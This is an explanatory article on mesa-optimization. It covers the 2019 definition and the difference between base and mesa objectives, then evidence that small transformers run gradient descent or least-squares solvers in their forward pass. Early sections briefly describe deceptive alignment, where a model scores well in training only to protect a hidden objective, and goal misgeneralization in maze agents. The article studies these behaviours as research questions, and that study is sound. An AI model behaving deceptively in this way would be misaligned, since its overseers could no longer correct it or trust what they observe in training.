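# Searching for learned optimization algorithms inside trained transformers

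## What a mesa-optimizer is and what would count as finding one

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that, as it runs, does its own search through possible outputs or plans and picks the ones that do well by an internal criterion. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in a 2019 AI safety paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. At the time, they could not point to any network that had clearly learned to do this. Researchers have since looked for mesa-optimizers in small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), game-playing networks and language models themselves. Whether they have found one depends a good deal on what should count.

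Programmers fix a neural network's architecture, which contains many adjustable values (the weights), and choose a loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Training then changes the weights to lower the loss, usually by gradient descent, which at each step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by acting in an environment, training raises a reward instead of lowering a loss. In both cases, training produces an algorithm that no programmer wrote. This algorithm may be a large collection of heuristics, which are learned rules that map features of the input to an output without considering alternatives. In principle, it may also be one that weighs alternatives each time it runs.

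### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The search space consists of possible outputs, policies (rules that assign actions to situations), plans or strategies. Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches among possible weights for settings with a low loss. So does a route planner that compares paths by length.

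"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training procedure the base optimizer. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer. The prefix "mesa" comes from a proposal for the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer sits above the base optimizer and has optimization as its assigned task, whereas a mesa-optimizer sits below it and optimizes only because doing so helped with some other task, such as getting through a maze.

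The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, so one system can be a mesa-optimizer while another that behaves identically is not. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no algorithm. The cap's designer did the searching, among possible tools for the job. Similarly, gradient descent has optimized most image classifiers to make few errors, but the classifiers do no optimizing themselves. A table that stores the correct answer for every input could not be a mesa-optimizer either. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic".

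This definition is hard to apply in practice because observing a network from outside cannot settle whether it qualifies. The distinction still matters in situations that never came up in training, where a stored answer is no help but a search can still find outputs that score well by its own criterion. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its objective when circumstances change. They flag this as an assumption and add in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent pursuit of a goal. Later critics of the definition took this doubt much further.

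*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole network that implements an optimization process. A common misreading is that the term refers to a small agent that grows somewhere inside the network. Gradient descent finds a mesa-optimizer the same way it finds any other algorithm that lowers the loss.

### Base, mesa and behavioural objectives

Each of the two optimizers has its own objective. The base objective is the loss or reward that training uses to choose among networks. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the network uses to choose among its own outputs. Programmers write the base objective but have no direct control over the mesa-objective.

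Hubinger and colleagues separate both from the behavioural objective, the goal a system appears to pursue, judging only by its behaviour. More formally, it is the objective that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning (a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour) would recover. Everything has a behavioural objective in this sense, even a brick, because one can always write down an objective that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the system does and 0 to anything else. Having a behavioural objective is therefore no evidence that a system performs search.

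An imagined maze shows how the objectives can differ. Suppose that training rewards an agent for reaching a door, and that every door in the training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn exactly the same reward during training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to a blue door, which would make it robustly aligned in the paper's terms. It might instead navigate just as skilfully to the red objects, which would make it pseudo-aligned. It might also fail to reach either.

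Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later trained a very similar agent. They rewarded it for reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze. After training, they offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time (102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). The worry about doors and redness is therefore justified for behaviour, but the experiment does not show a mesa-objective. Langosco and colleagues infer the goal from the agent's path. They formally test whether that path is more probable for a reward-seeking agent than for an arbitrary policy, and the test does not require the network to search.

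"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) warns that training can leave a mismatch between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Training selects networks by their outputs, so any mesa-objective that yields good outputs on the training data will pass, and there may be many such objectives for each one the programmers had in mind. A network that stays competent in a new setting while pursuing a different objective can do much more harm than one that breaks down, and the harder it optimizes, the more extreme its actions may be. The paper is most concerned about deceptive alignment, where a mesa-optimizer models the base objective and scores well on it only so that training will leave its own objective alone. The paper describes its analysis as speculative and takes the view that the systems of 2019 produced no dangerous mesa-optimizers.

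### Expectations without an example

Hubinger and colleagues did have a view about where learned search should turn up. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which calls for a different policy. Training has a total budget P of optimization effort, which they count in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of possibilities. Building a network that can do x bits of optimization while it runs uses up f(x) of the budget, and training must spread the remainder over all N situations. Each situation then receives

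(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks but x does not, so varied environments should favour networks that search at run time over networks that store tuned responses. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One is that the cost f(x) does not depend on how varied the environment is. The model still suggests plausible places to look. According to the paper, a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, and a general method for solving mazes takes fewer bits to describe than a long list of turns.

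They lacked a case. Their concrete illustration was TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning network that Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, had designed to plan. TreeQN encodes the present state as a vector and applies a learned transition function once for each available action to predict the next state. It repeats this until it has a tree of all action sequences up to a fixed depth. Learned reward and value functions score the predicted states, and a backup step combines these scores back to the root to estimate how good each action is now.

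TreeQN has all the parts of a search, but training supplies only the functions. The programmers built in the tree and the backup, so TreeQN is, in the words of Hubinger and colleagues, "an optimizer by design". Hubinger and colleagues treated a similar algorithm arising in a network without a built-in tree as a hypothetical case. Even in TreeQN, it is uncertain what the search ranges over. When Farquhar and colleagues added a training term to make the predicted states match the actual ones, performance did not improve, and they left open how to get reliably interpretable plans.

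In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues judged that the closest thing to an example of a learned optimizer came from research on meta-learning, where a network learns how to learn. Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had both claimed in 2016 to have trained networks that ran their own reinforcement-learning procedure. Wang's group argued that their network must contain such a procedure because it solved very varied tasks without retraining. That argument infers the procedure from behaviour, which is insufficient evidence under the definition. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer, because interpretability was limited and there was no precise and general definition of "optimizer".

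### How a transformer works

Most of the networks that researchers have looked inside since then are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In a language model, tokens are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama model, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. In other models, tokens may be numbers, steps of a path or squares of a board. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation.

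Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, lets each position collect information from other positions, though in a language model it can read only from itself and earlier positions. Several attention heads work in parallel, each with its own learned rule for which positions to read from and what information to take. The second part, a feedforward network (also called a multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately.

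Neither part overwrites the vector it reads. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, each adds its output to what is already there:

state after the layer = state before it + attention output + feedforward output.

This running sum at each position is the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the streams as parallel channels and notes that different heads may use small, non-overlapping parts of a stream, so one vector can hold several kinds of information. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

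A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output with the weights fixed. A model that writes text does one pass per token, adding each new token to its input before running again. A single pass has only as many sequential steps as the model has layers. Any search that a transformer performs without writing down intermediate results has to fit within that depth, which severely limits methods such as tree search.

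### Tools for looking inside

The simplest tool is the probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, researchers might record a maze-solving network's activations on thousands of mazes and train a probe to predict which square lies on the shortest path. If the probe does well on new mazes, the information is present in the activations, but, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, the network may not use it. A sufficiently powerful probe might even compute the path itself from a faithful copy of the maze in the activations, so researchers prefer simple probes and compare them with probes on untrained networks.

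Testing whether a model uses some information requires intervening on its activations. In activation patching, researchers replace an activation with one from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard example with three forward passes. On a prompt about the city of the Eiffel Tower, a language model predicts "Paris". On a matching prompt about the Colosseum, it predicts "Rome". The third pass runs the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter swaps in one activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the prediction changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the difference. If nothing changes, the relevant information is elsewhere.

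Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by substituting its average over many inputs, and measures what the network loses. It is easy to overestimate or underestimate a component's importance from the result. Setting the contribution to zero can push the network into a state it never enters in normal use, in which case the damage is poor evidence of the component's ordinary role. Other components also sometimes compensate for the missing one, which Ferrando and colleagues discuss as self-repair, so an important component can seem unimportant.

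Steering adds a chosen vector to a network's activations to change its output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that this shows what the vector can make the network do. Patching in a whole state from a real run instead shows what the network itself does. So if adding a vector bends an agent's path towards a chosen square, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the agent normally uses such a vector to navigate.

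### A ladder of evidence

Claims about a trained network can be ranked by how much they assert. The weakest is that a probe can decode some piece of information from the activations. A stronger claim is that the network uses that information to produce its output. A still stronger claim specifies the algorithm, including which quantities the network computes, in what order, and how it combines them. The strongest claim identifies the objective by which the algorithm selects. Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the next.

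The most common gap is between what can be decoded from a model's activations and what the model uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses certain requests. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable there, but this does not show that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes the rate of refusal, then the intervention has that effect under the conditions tested, which is still not enough to identify *the* mechanism of refusal. The paper also notes cases where a probe reads a property accurately but steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour.

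Showing that a model uses a component does not necessarily reveal the algorithm. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three mid-sized language models. In one of them, ablating five heads damaged the model's arithmetic with clock times far more than its other abilities. Restoring the leading head's normal activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by ablating that head, and task information was readable from heads selected in this way. Still, the leading head did not carry a signal specifically for addition. Moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but an activation from a prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338. Quirke tested only some combinations of model and task, and does not claim that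 signals that transfer between prompts are absent elsewhere.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model a list of sub-tasks and found 122 attention heads whose combined output encodes the next one. A readout from these heads described the upcoming operation correctly about 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began to write it. When they inserted the same encoding into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same operation there. This is good evidence that the model represents what it is about to do and acts on that representation, but it is not evidence of search. The prompt had already given the sub-tasks and their order, and a model can encode the next step without comparing it with other steps.

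Look-ahead differs from search in the same way. A network looks ahead if it represents future moves or states and uses them to choose its present output. It may follow only a single line of play, whereas search requires scoring several candidates and selecting among them. Showing that a network uses a future move is therefore not enough to show that it searched for that move.

Some researchers doubt that a mesa-objective can be found inside a network. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes training up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and concludes that goals are not directly encoded. A classifier that read the networks' weights did no better than chance at telling which task each had learned. This seems to be weak evidence about mesa-optimizers, because linear networks like these do not search and so have no mesa-objective under the 2019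 definition. The test also read only raw weights, not the activations of a running network.

A more telling difficulty is that an agent may have no single objective to identify. Langosco and colleagues trained one of their maze agents with its reward, a piece of cheese, always near the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found several context-dependent goals inside this agent, represented redundantly and in scattered parts of the network. To make a convincing case that a network has a single objective, researchers would want to alter the supposed criterion inside it, see its choices shift accordingly, and check the result on inputs where the training objective and its rivals disagree, such as blue doors and red objects.

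### The four questions

A network must meet four conditions to be a mesa-optimizer under the original 2019 definition. Each condition can be phrased as a question about a particular network.

1. **Are there several candidates?** The definition requires a search through a space. An agent in the red-door maze would have to consider more than one route or destination, and not just compute the next step from the look of the corridor. The candidates need not exist side by side. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as a search, and it holds one set of weights at a time and keeps revising it.

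2. **Is there an internal criterion that scores them?** The objective has to be represented within the system. For the maze agent this would be some quantity that is higher for routes that end at a door, or at something red. An observer's ability to describe the agent as door-seeking does not meet the condition, because a bottle cap would pass that test too.

3. **Does the score determine the output?** An optimizer picks elements because they score high. A network might compute how promising each route is and then move by habit, in which case a probe would find the scores and patching them would change nothing.

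4. **Was all this learned, with a criterion that could differ from the training loss?** TreeQN fails here, because its programmers built the search. The second half of the question matters for safety. If the architecture or the task fixes the internal criterion in advance, there is no room for the agent that learned to look for red things when its makers meant doors.

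## Gradient descent in attention layers trained on linear regression

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues described small trained transformers as mesa-optimizers, based on the transformers' weights as well as their behaviour. The transformers solved linear regression problems. Each problem gives examples that pair an input x (a list of numbers) with a label y (one number), and the task is to find a list of coefficients w such that w·x, the sum of the numbers in x each multiplied by its coefficient, is close to y. According to von Oswald and colleagues, the transformers do this by gradient descent within a single forward pass.

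The network's own weights are fixed after training, but the regression weights differ from problem to problem, so the network has to work them out, at least implicitly, from the examples in its input. Its predictions improve as the input contains more examples, even though its own weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning.

### The regression task

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, devised the training task that most of this work has used. For each problem, they drew 20 random regression weights and a series of random inputs, then computed the labels without adding noise. The network received the examples one after another and had to predict each label from its input and the examples before it. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with 9.5 million parameters for 500,000 steps, using 64 new problems at each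 step and no text. Von Oswald and colleagues scored their networks only on the label they predicted for a final test input, which was given without its label.

The natural baseline is ordinary least squares, which picks the regression weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. No method does better on this task. With 20 examples, least squares makes no error, while Garg and colleagues' network had an average error of 0.02 (squared error divided by the number of dimensions). With 40 examples, the network's error fell to 0.0006.

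Memorizing the training weights cannot explain this. Training used 32 million sets of regression weights, and Garg and colleagues calculated that choosing the best of these for each new problem would still leave an error of around 0.2. A network they trained on only 10,000 sets did about as well, although choosing the best of those would leave an error of around 0.5. This is good evidence that the network contains a general method for fitting linear functions, but it doesn't show which method.

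### How one attention layer can take a gradient step

In an attention layer, each position in the sequence supplies a key vector and a value vector, and the position that receives information supplies a query vector. The layer scores each key against the query by taking their dot product (multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results). It then adds up the values in proportion to the scores. A standard transformer first passes the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to 1. Leaving out softmax gives linear attention:

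change at position j = P × Σᵢ valueᵢ (keyᵢ · queryⱼ).

The sum runs over the examples i, and P is a matrix that rescales the result.

Now take a regression problem with N examples and some current regression weights w. The squared-error loss is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

A gradient step of size η changes the regression weights by

Δw = −(η/N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

If w starts at zero, the prediction for the test input after one step is

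Δw · x_test = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_test).

This is linear attention with the labels as values, the example inputs as keys and the test input as the query.

Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down network weights that make a layer compute exactly one step of gradient descent. Each token holds one pair (x, y), and the test token holds the test input with a zero in place of its label. The key and query matrices copy x and discard y. The value matrix discards x and outputs −y, and the projection matrix P multiplies by η/N, the learning rate divided by the number of training pairs. The layer then writes the negative of the prediction into the test token's label slot, and multiplying by −1 recovers the prediction. If the regression weights w do not start at zero, the value matrix also contains the starting weights, so each value is the current error w·xᵢ − yᵢ.

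Suppose the training pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the starting weight is 0, the test input is 3, and the step size (here η/N) is 0.1. One step of gradient descent changes the weight by 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, so the prediction is 1 × 3 = 3. The attention layer gets the same answer without computing a weight. It multiplies each label by its own input and by the test input, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by the step size: 0.1 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 3.

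The minus sign matters when there are several layers. The first layer updates the examples along with the test token, subtracting the new regression weight's prediction from each label, so the labels 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. A second identical layer uses these residuals as its labels and so takes a second gradient step.

| Layers | Implied regression weight | Leftover labels | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
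| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

The best weight is 2, which predicts 6, and each layer halves the remaining distance. An observer can infer the regression weights, but the network holds only the leftover labels and the running prediction.

### Whether training finds this solution

A construction like this shows that a transformer could run an algorithm, but not that training produces one that does. Researchers have produced many such constructions. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can take a gradient step, or can update an exact solution one example at a time. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that transformers with linear attention can approximate methods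 more powerful than gradient descent for logistic regression, where the labels are categories instead of quantities.

Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single layer of linear attention from small random weights and compared it with the constructed layer. Each regression problem had 10 examples with 10 input dimensions. They tuned the constructed layer's step size on 10,000 problems and compared the two layers on 10,000 more. The layers' predictions agreed closely, as did the sensitivity of those predictions to the test input, which for these layers amounts to the implied regression weights.

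The researchers recognized that two different algorithms could pass these tests, so they also compared the network weights directly. The trained and constructed matrices differed by a rescaling that has no effect on the output. After correcting for it, the matrices visibly matched, and a layer with weights halfway between the two performed as well as either. Both layers' errors rose steeply on inputs outside the range −1 to 1, because a step size tuned for that range is too large for bigger inputs. Both also failed when the researchers applied the same layer repeatedly, but improved steadily over 50 applications when each update was reduced to 75% of its normal size.

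For this one-layer network, the evidence seems sufficient to identify the computation, since it covers the weights and the failures as well as the normal outputs. However, the match with gradient descent depends on the variety of the training problems. A layer trained repeatedly on only 128 problems did not behave like gradient descent, whereas the match was nearly perfect with more than about 2,000. This is consistent with Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that varied tasks favour computing an answer at run time.

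The match with gradient descent also depends on the simplified layer. When von Oswald and colleagues put softmax back, a layer with one attention head could not match a gradient step. Two heads came much closer, because the unwanted parts of their contributions nearly cancelled out. Adding the normalization that standard transformers use made the match worse. In another experiment, inputs and labels arrived in separate tokens, as they do in the task of Garg and colleagues. A two-layer network then performed only as well as one gradient step. Its first layer appeared to copy each label next to its input, which left only the second layer to take the step.

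### A proof for one layer

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning*, put the one-layer result on a firmer footing. They considered problems with normally distributed inputs and asked which single layer of linear attention has the lowest possible training loss. The answer is a layer that takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix, so that the step can be longer in some directions than in others. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance λ, the best step size is

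1 / [(n + 1)λ/n + T/n],

where n is the number of examples and T is the total variance over all directions. If the inputs have variance 1 in each of d directions, this becomes n / (n + d + 1), and the method is ordinary gradient descent. In 20 dimensions, the best step size is about 0.66 for problems with 40 examples and about 0.19 for problems with 5. The smaller step is sensible, since a few examples say little about 20 regression weights.

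Training learns the preconditioning matrix from the whole range of problems and fixes it in the network's weights. The forward pass then takes a gradient descent step without adjusting the matrix.

A theorem about which weights minimize the loss does not guarantee that training finds them. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proved that gradient descent converges to this solution for a single layer. The results for deeper networks are weaker. Ahn and colleagues mostly showed that certain preconditioned methods correspond to critical points, where the loss is essentially flat and training could stop, and that there can be more than one such point. In their experiments, three-layer networks converged to the predicted weights, with a loss close to zero. However, they had restricted the form of the weight matrices in advance, which ruled out many other solutions.

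### Deeper networks and the case for Newton's method

Plain gradient descent no longer describes the trained networks well once they have a second layer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their networks did better than the same number of gradient steps, and that a variant they call GD++ fitted well. In GD++, each layer also transforms the inputs, replacing x with (I − γXXᵀ)x, where the columns of X are the example inputs and γ is a small number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. For a network that applies the same layer twice, the fit was almost perfect. For five separate layers, they had to tune γ and the step size for each layer, ten numbers in all, which makes the match less persuasive than one that needs only a single step size. Averaging the trained and constructed weights also no longer worked reliably.

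Akyürek and colleagues compared the predictions of standard softmax transformers with those of textbook methods and found that the closest match depended on depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large regression weights. Networks with eight or more layers matched least squares. When there were fewer examples than dimensions, many sets of regression weights fitted the examples perfectly, and a 16-layer network still agreed with the least-squares solution with the smallest weights.

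When Akyürek and colleagues added random errors to the labels, ridge regression became the best match for the transformer's predictions. The best-fitting penalty grew with the amount of noise, and at every noise level they tried, it was the penalty that Bayesian statistics gives as optimal.

They also used probes to look for intermediate results. The probes could recover the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, from around layer 7, and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. They did clearly worse at recovering such sums from a network whose regression weights never changed, so that it had nothing to learn in context. This order is expected if the network fits the examples step by step, but it does not distinguish gradient descent from an exact solution, because both begin with this sum.

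Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that gradient descent was the wrong comparison. Gradient descent is a first-order method, meaning that it uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use the curvature, and need far fewer steps. The least-squares solution is S⁻¹b, where S summarizes how the inputs vary together and b is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The difficult part is the inverse of S. Iterative Newton's method keeps an estimate M of this inverse and repeatedly replaces it with

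2M − MSM.

In the worked example, S = 1² + 2² = 5 and b = 2×1 + 4×2 = 10. An initial estimate of M = 0.1 gives a regression weight of 1, the same as one gradient step. The next three estimates of M are 0.15, 0.1875 and about 0.1992, which give weights of 1.5, 1.875 and about 1.992. Gradient descent takes seven steps, rather than three, to get from 1 to 1.992. The difference in the number of steps can be very large when there are many dimensions and the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

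Fu and colleagues trained transformers on the linear regression task of Garg and colleagues and fitted a separate readout to each layer to track how predictions improved across layers. Each middle layer improved the predictions about as much as three iterations of Newton's method, and some single layers improved them as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps. Inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others greatly slow gradient descent, but they had little effect on the transformers. Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can run Newton's method with one layer per iteration plus a fixed number of extra layers.

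These results seem to rule out the idea that networks of this kind take one plain gradient step per layer. They are weaker evidence for Newton's method, because they compare only predictions and rates of progress, and another fast method could produce similar ones. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) offers a plausible explanation of the resemblance to Newton's method. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a variant of gradient descent can approximate the matrix inverse implicitly and converge just as fast. They argue that this supports their view, since such a variant is effectively second-order. Von Oswald and colleagues had also noticed that the input transformation in GD++ resembles the first terms of a series for a matrix inverse. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the two papers' titles suggest, and is partly about what to call a method between gradient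 descent and Newton's method.

### Why matching predictions do not identify the algorithm

On this task, the best prediction for any set of examples and test input is the average of the possible labels given the examples. Training pushes every network towards this prediction. On noiseless data, least squares agrees with gradient descent and Newton's method when both are run for long enough, and a network that has learned the task well will agree with all three. In the worked example, dividing 10 by 5 also gives the best weight, without any iteration. Close agreement with any of these methods on ordinary problems is therefore mainly a sign that training worked.

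Even when the weights are fully known, the same computation can be described in more than one way. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that one gradient step from zero is mathematically the same as kernel smoothing, which predicts a new label by adding up the known labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. For a one-layer network, both descriptions are equally accurate. They consider the smoothing view limited because it covers only a single layer, whereas deeper networks can update the labels repeatedly and so reduce the error further. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that the case for calling the process optimization depends on the deeper networks, where the algorithm is less certain.

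Unusual data can distinguish methods that agree on ordinary data. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered examples to make a network give a prediction of the attacker's choice. They proved that changing one example is enough when the network is a single layer of linear attention. The worked example shows why. To make the layer predict 30 for the test input 3, an attacker can solve 0.1 × (2×1×3 + y×2×3) = 30 and change the second label from 4 to 49. Least squares is vulnerable to the same kind of attack, but with the labels 2 and 49 it predicts 60. An attack designed for one method will usually miss its target on another, so researchers can test whether two systems run the same algorithm by checking whether attacks transfer between them.

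Anwar and colleagues ran this test on 20-dimensional problems. Attacks that worked on the linear layer failed on GPT-2-style transformers. Attacks also transferred poorly between those transformers and least squares, and even between larger transformers that differed only in their random training seed and did equally well on ordinary problems. They transferred readily between smaller transformers. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the larger networks may have learned different algorithms for the same task, and that earlier explanations based on gradient descent or least squares are in doubt.

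This is strong evidence that the larger networks do not run any of these methods exactly. It is less clear that they run something altogether different in normal use. A network might approximate least squares well within the range of its training inputs but make errors specific to that network outside it, where an attacker searching for damaging examples is likely to end up. The finding does mean that an algorithm identified in one large network may not be the one another network uses, even if both have the same architecture and training.

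### The four questions

Von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a network that learns models by gradient descent in its forward pass, a somewhat looser definition than the one from 2019.

A single layer revises a fixed starting point once, which is hardly a search among several candidates. A stack of layers passes through a series of candidates, in the form of implied regression weights such as 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as a search, so a stack that works this way would count as one too. Nobody has established that the layers of large standard transformers work this way.

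**Is there an internal criterion that scores candidate solutions?** The constructed network never computes the squared error, but it does carry the residuals (the errors of the current fit) and uses them to compute the next update. Whether this counts as an objective "explicitly represented within the system" depends on how strictly one reads the phrase. The same is true of most programs that run gradient descent, which need the gradient of the loss but not its value.

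**Does the score determine the output?** In the linear networks it does, because the prediction is the sum of the steps.

Training found the weights, but it is harder to show that the network's inner criterion could differ from the training loss, because the task is itself learning from examples. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* describes this kind of training as "learning a learning algorithm". Any network that succeeds has to fit the examples in some way, so finding a fitting procedure inside is not very surprising. The inner criterion is squared error on the examples and the training loss is squared error on the test label, which leaves much less room for a mismatch than in the earlier example of doors and red things.

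When an attacker changes the label 4 to 49, the linear layer still takes its usual step towards fitting the examples, but its prediction ends up far from the true answer of 6. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to the learned method's inability to recognize and discard outliers. They also found that GPT-2-type transformers became much more resistant when training included corrupted examples. The vulnerability therefore seems to come from training on clean data, and there is no sign of an objective that would persist under different training. A more demanding test would use a task that is not divided into examples and labels, such as predicting the next item in a sequence.

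## Learned least-squares solvers in transformers trained to predict the next observation

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023, revised 2024), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues ran this more demanding test. They trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence of numerical observations, much as language models learn to predict text. They argue that the networks learned to fit a linear model to each sequence as it unfolded and to predict with that model. They again call the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer.

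### The sequences

In the simplest task, each observation s is a list of ten numbers, and the next observation follows from the present one:

sₜ₊₁ = W sₜ + noise.

W is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects each observation as a point in ten-dimensional space. Each sequence of 50 observations has its own W, so the network has to infer W from the observations it has received so far.

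Two other tasks are harder. In the partially observed task, a hidden state of 15 numbers evolves in the same way, but the transformer receives only five numbers at each step, each a random mixture of the 15. In the nonlinear task, a small neural network transforms the state before W multiplies it.

Training a transformer to predict the next observation does less to force it to learn a least-squares solver than training it on regression problems, where the assigned task is to learn from examples. The loss measures only how well the network predicts the next observation, and nothing in the sequence marks some numbers as inputs and others as labels. The network has to learn that division as well as a way to fit the examples.

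The training data leaves networks few alternatives to least squares. Each sequence has a new W, so a network can't memorize the answer. In the simplest task, fitting each observation to the one before it by least squares also gives the most likely W, so any network that predicts well must come close to the least-squares predictions. To test how much the variety of the data matters, von Oswald and colleagues trained other networks on sequences that all shared one W. A single attention layer then did far better than a gradient step. They found no trace of the proposed algorithm in its weights and only weak signs of it in probes of deeper networks. These networks seem to have stored W instead.

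### The proposed algorithm

At time t, the network has received t − 1 pairs of consecutive observations. A candidate matrix Φ predicts the second member of each pair from the first, with a total squared error of

Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖², for i from 1 to t − 1.

According to von Oswald and colleagues, the network lowers this error and then predicts Φsₜ.

The transformer first has to build the pairs. The sequence 1, 2, 4 contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which were the training examples in the worked regression problem. However, each position starts with a single observation. As in the two-layer regression network, an early layer therefore copies the previous observation into each position, so that the position holding 4 also holds 2. The paper calls this token binding.

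Proposition 1 concerns the next stage. Suppose that the token at time t already has three parts, [Φ₀sₜ, sₜ, sₜ₋₁], where Φ₀ is a starting guess for the matrix. There are then weights with which one head of linear attention turns the token into

[(Φ₀ − η∇Lₜ(Φ₀))sₜ, sₜ, sₜ₋₁].

The first part now holds the prediction after one gradient step of size η. The derivation is the same as for regression, except that the key is the earlier observation of each pair, the query is the present observation, and the value is the current error. The layer takes this step at every position at once, and each position has its own objective, built from the pairs available by that time.

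Repeating the layer does not simply add more gradient steps, because each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. Errors stored at an early position therefore come from a fit to fewer pairs than errors stored later. Von Oswald and colleagues expect this method to be biased and slower than ordinary gradient descent.

Proposition 2 gets around this by using most of the layers to transform the input. It adds a penalty of (1/2λ)‖Φ‖² to the objective, which discourages large entries in Φ. The best prediction is then

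(Σᵢ sᵢ₊₁sᵢᵀ) (Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ sₜ.

The inverse is the hard part. Once the network has the vector (Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹sₜ, known as the preconditioned input, a single gradient step from zero completes the calculation. Proposition 2 states that a stack of linear attention layers can approximate this vector at all positions at once, and that the approximation error shrinks as the number of layers grows. In its simplest form, each layer improves an estimate z by

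z ← z + α[sₜ − (Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ + I/λ)z],

where α is a step size. A faster version also uses the change made by the previous layer.

For the same pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with 1/λ = 1 and the earlier query of 3 in place of sₜ, the sum of squares plus the penalty is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, so the preconditioned input is 3/6 = 0.5. Multiplying this by the sum of products, 10, gives a prediction of 5. If z starts at 0.3 and α is 0.1, the next two estimates are 0.42 and 0.468. These three values of z give predictions of 3, 4.2 and 4.68, which approach 5 with more layers.

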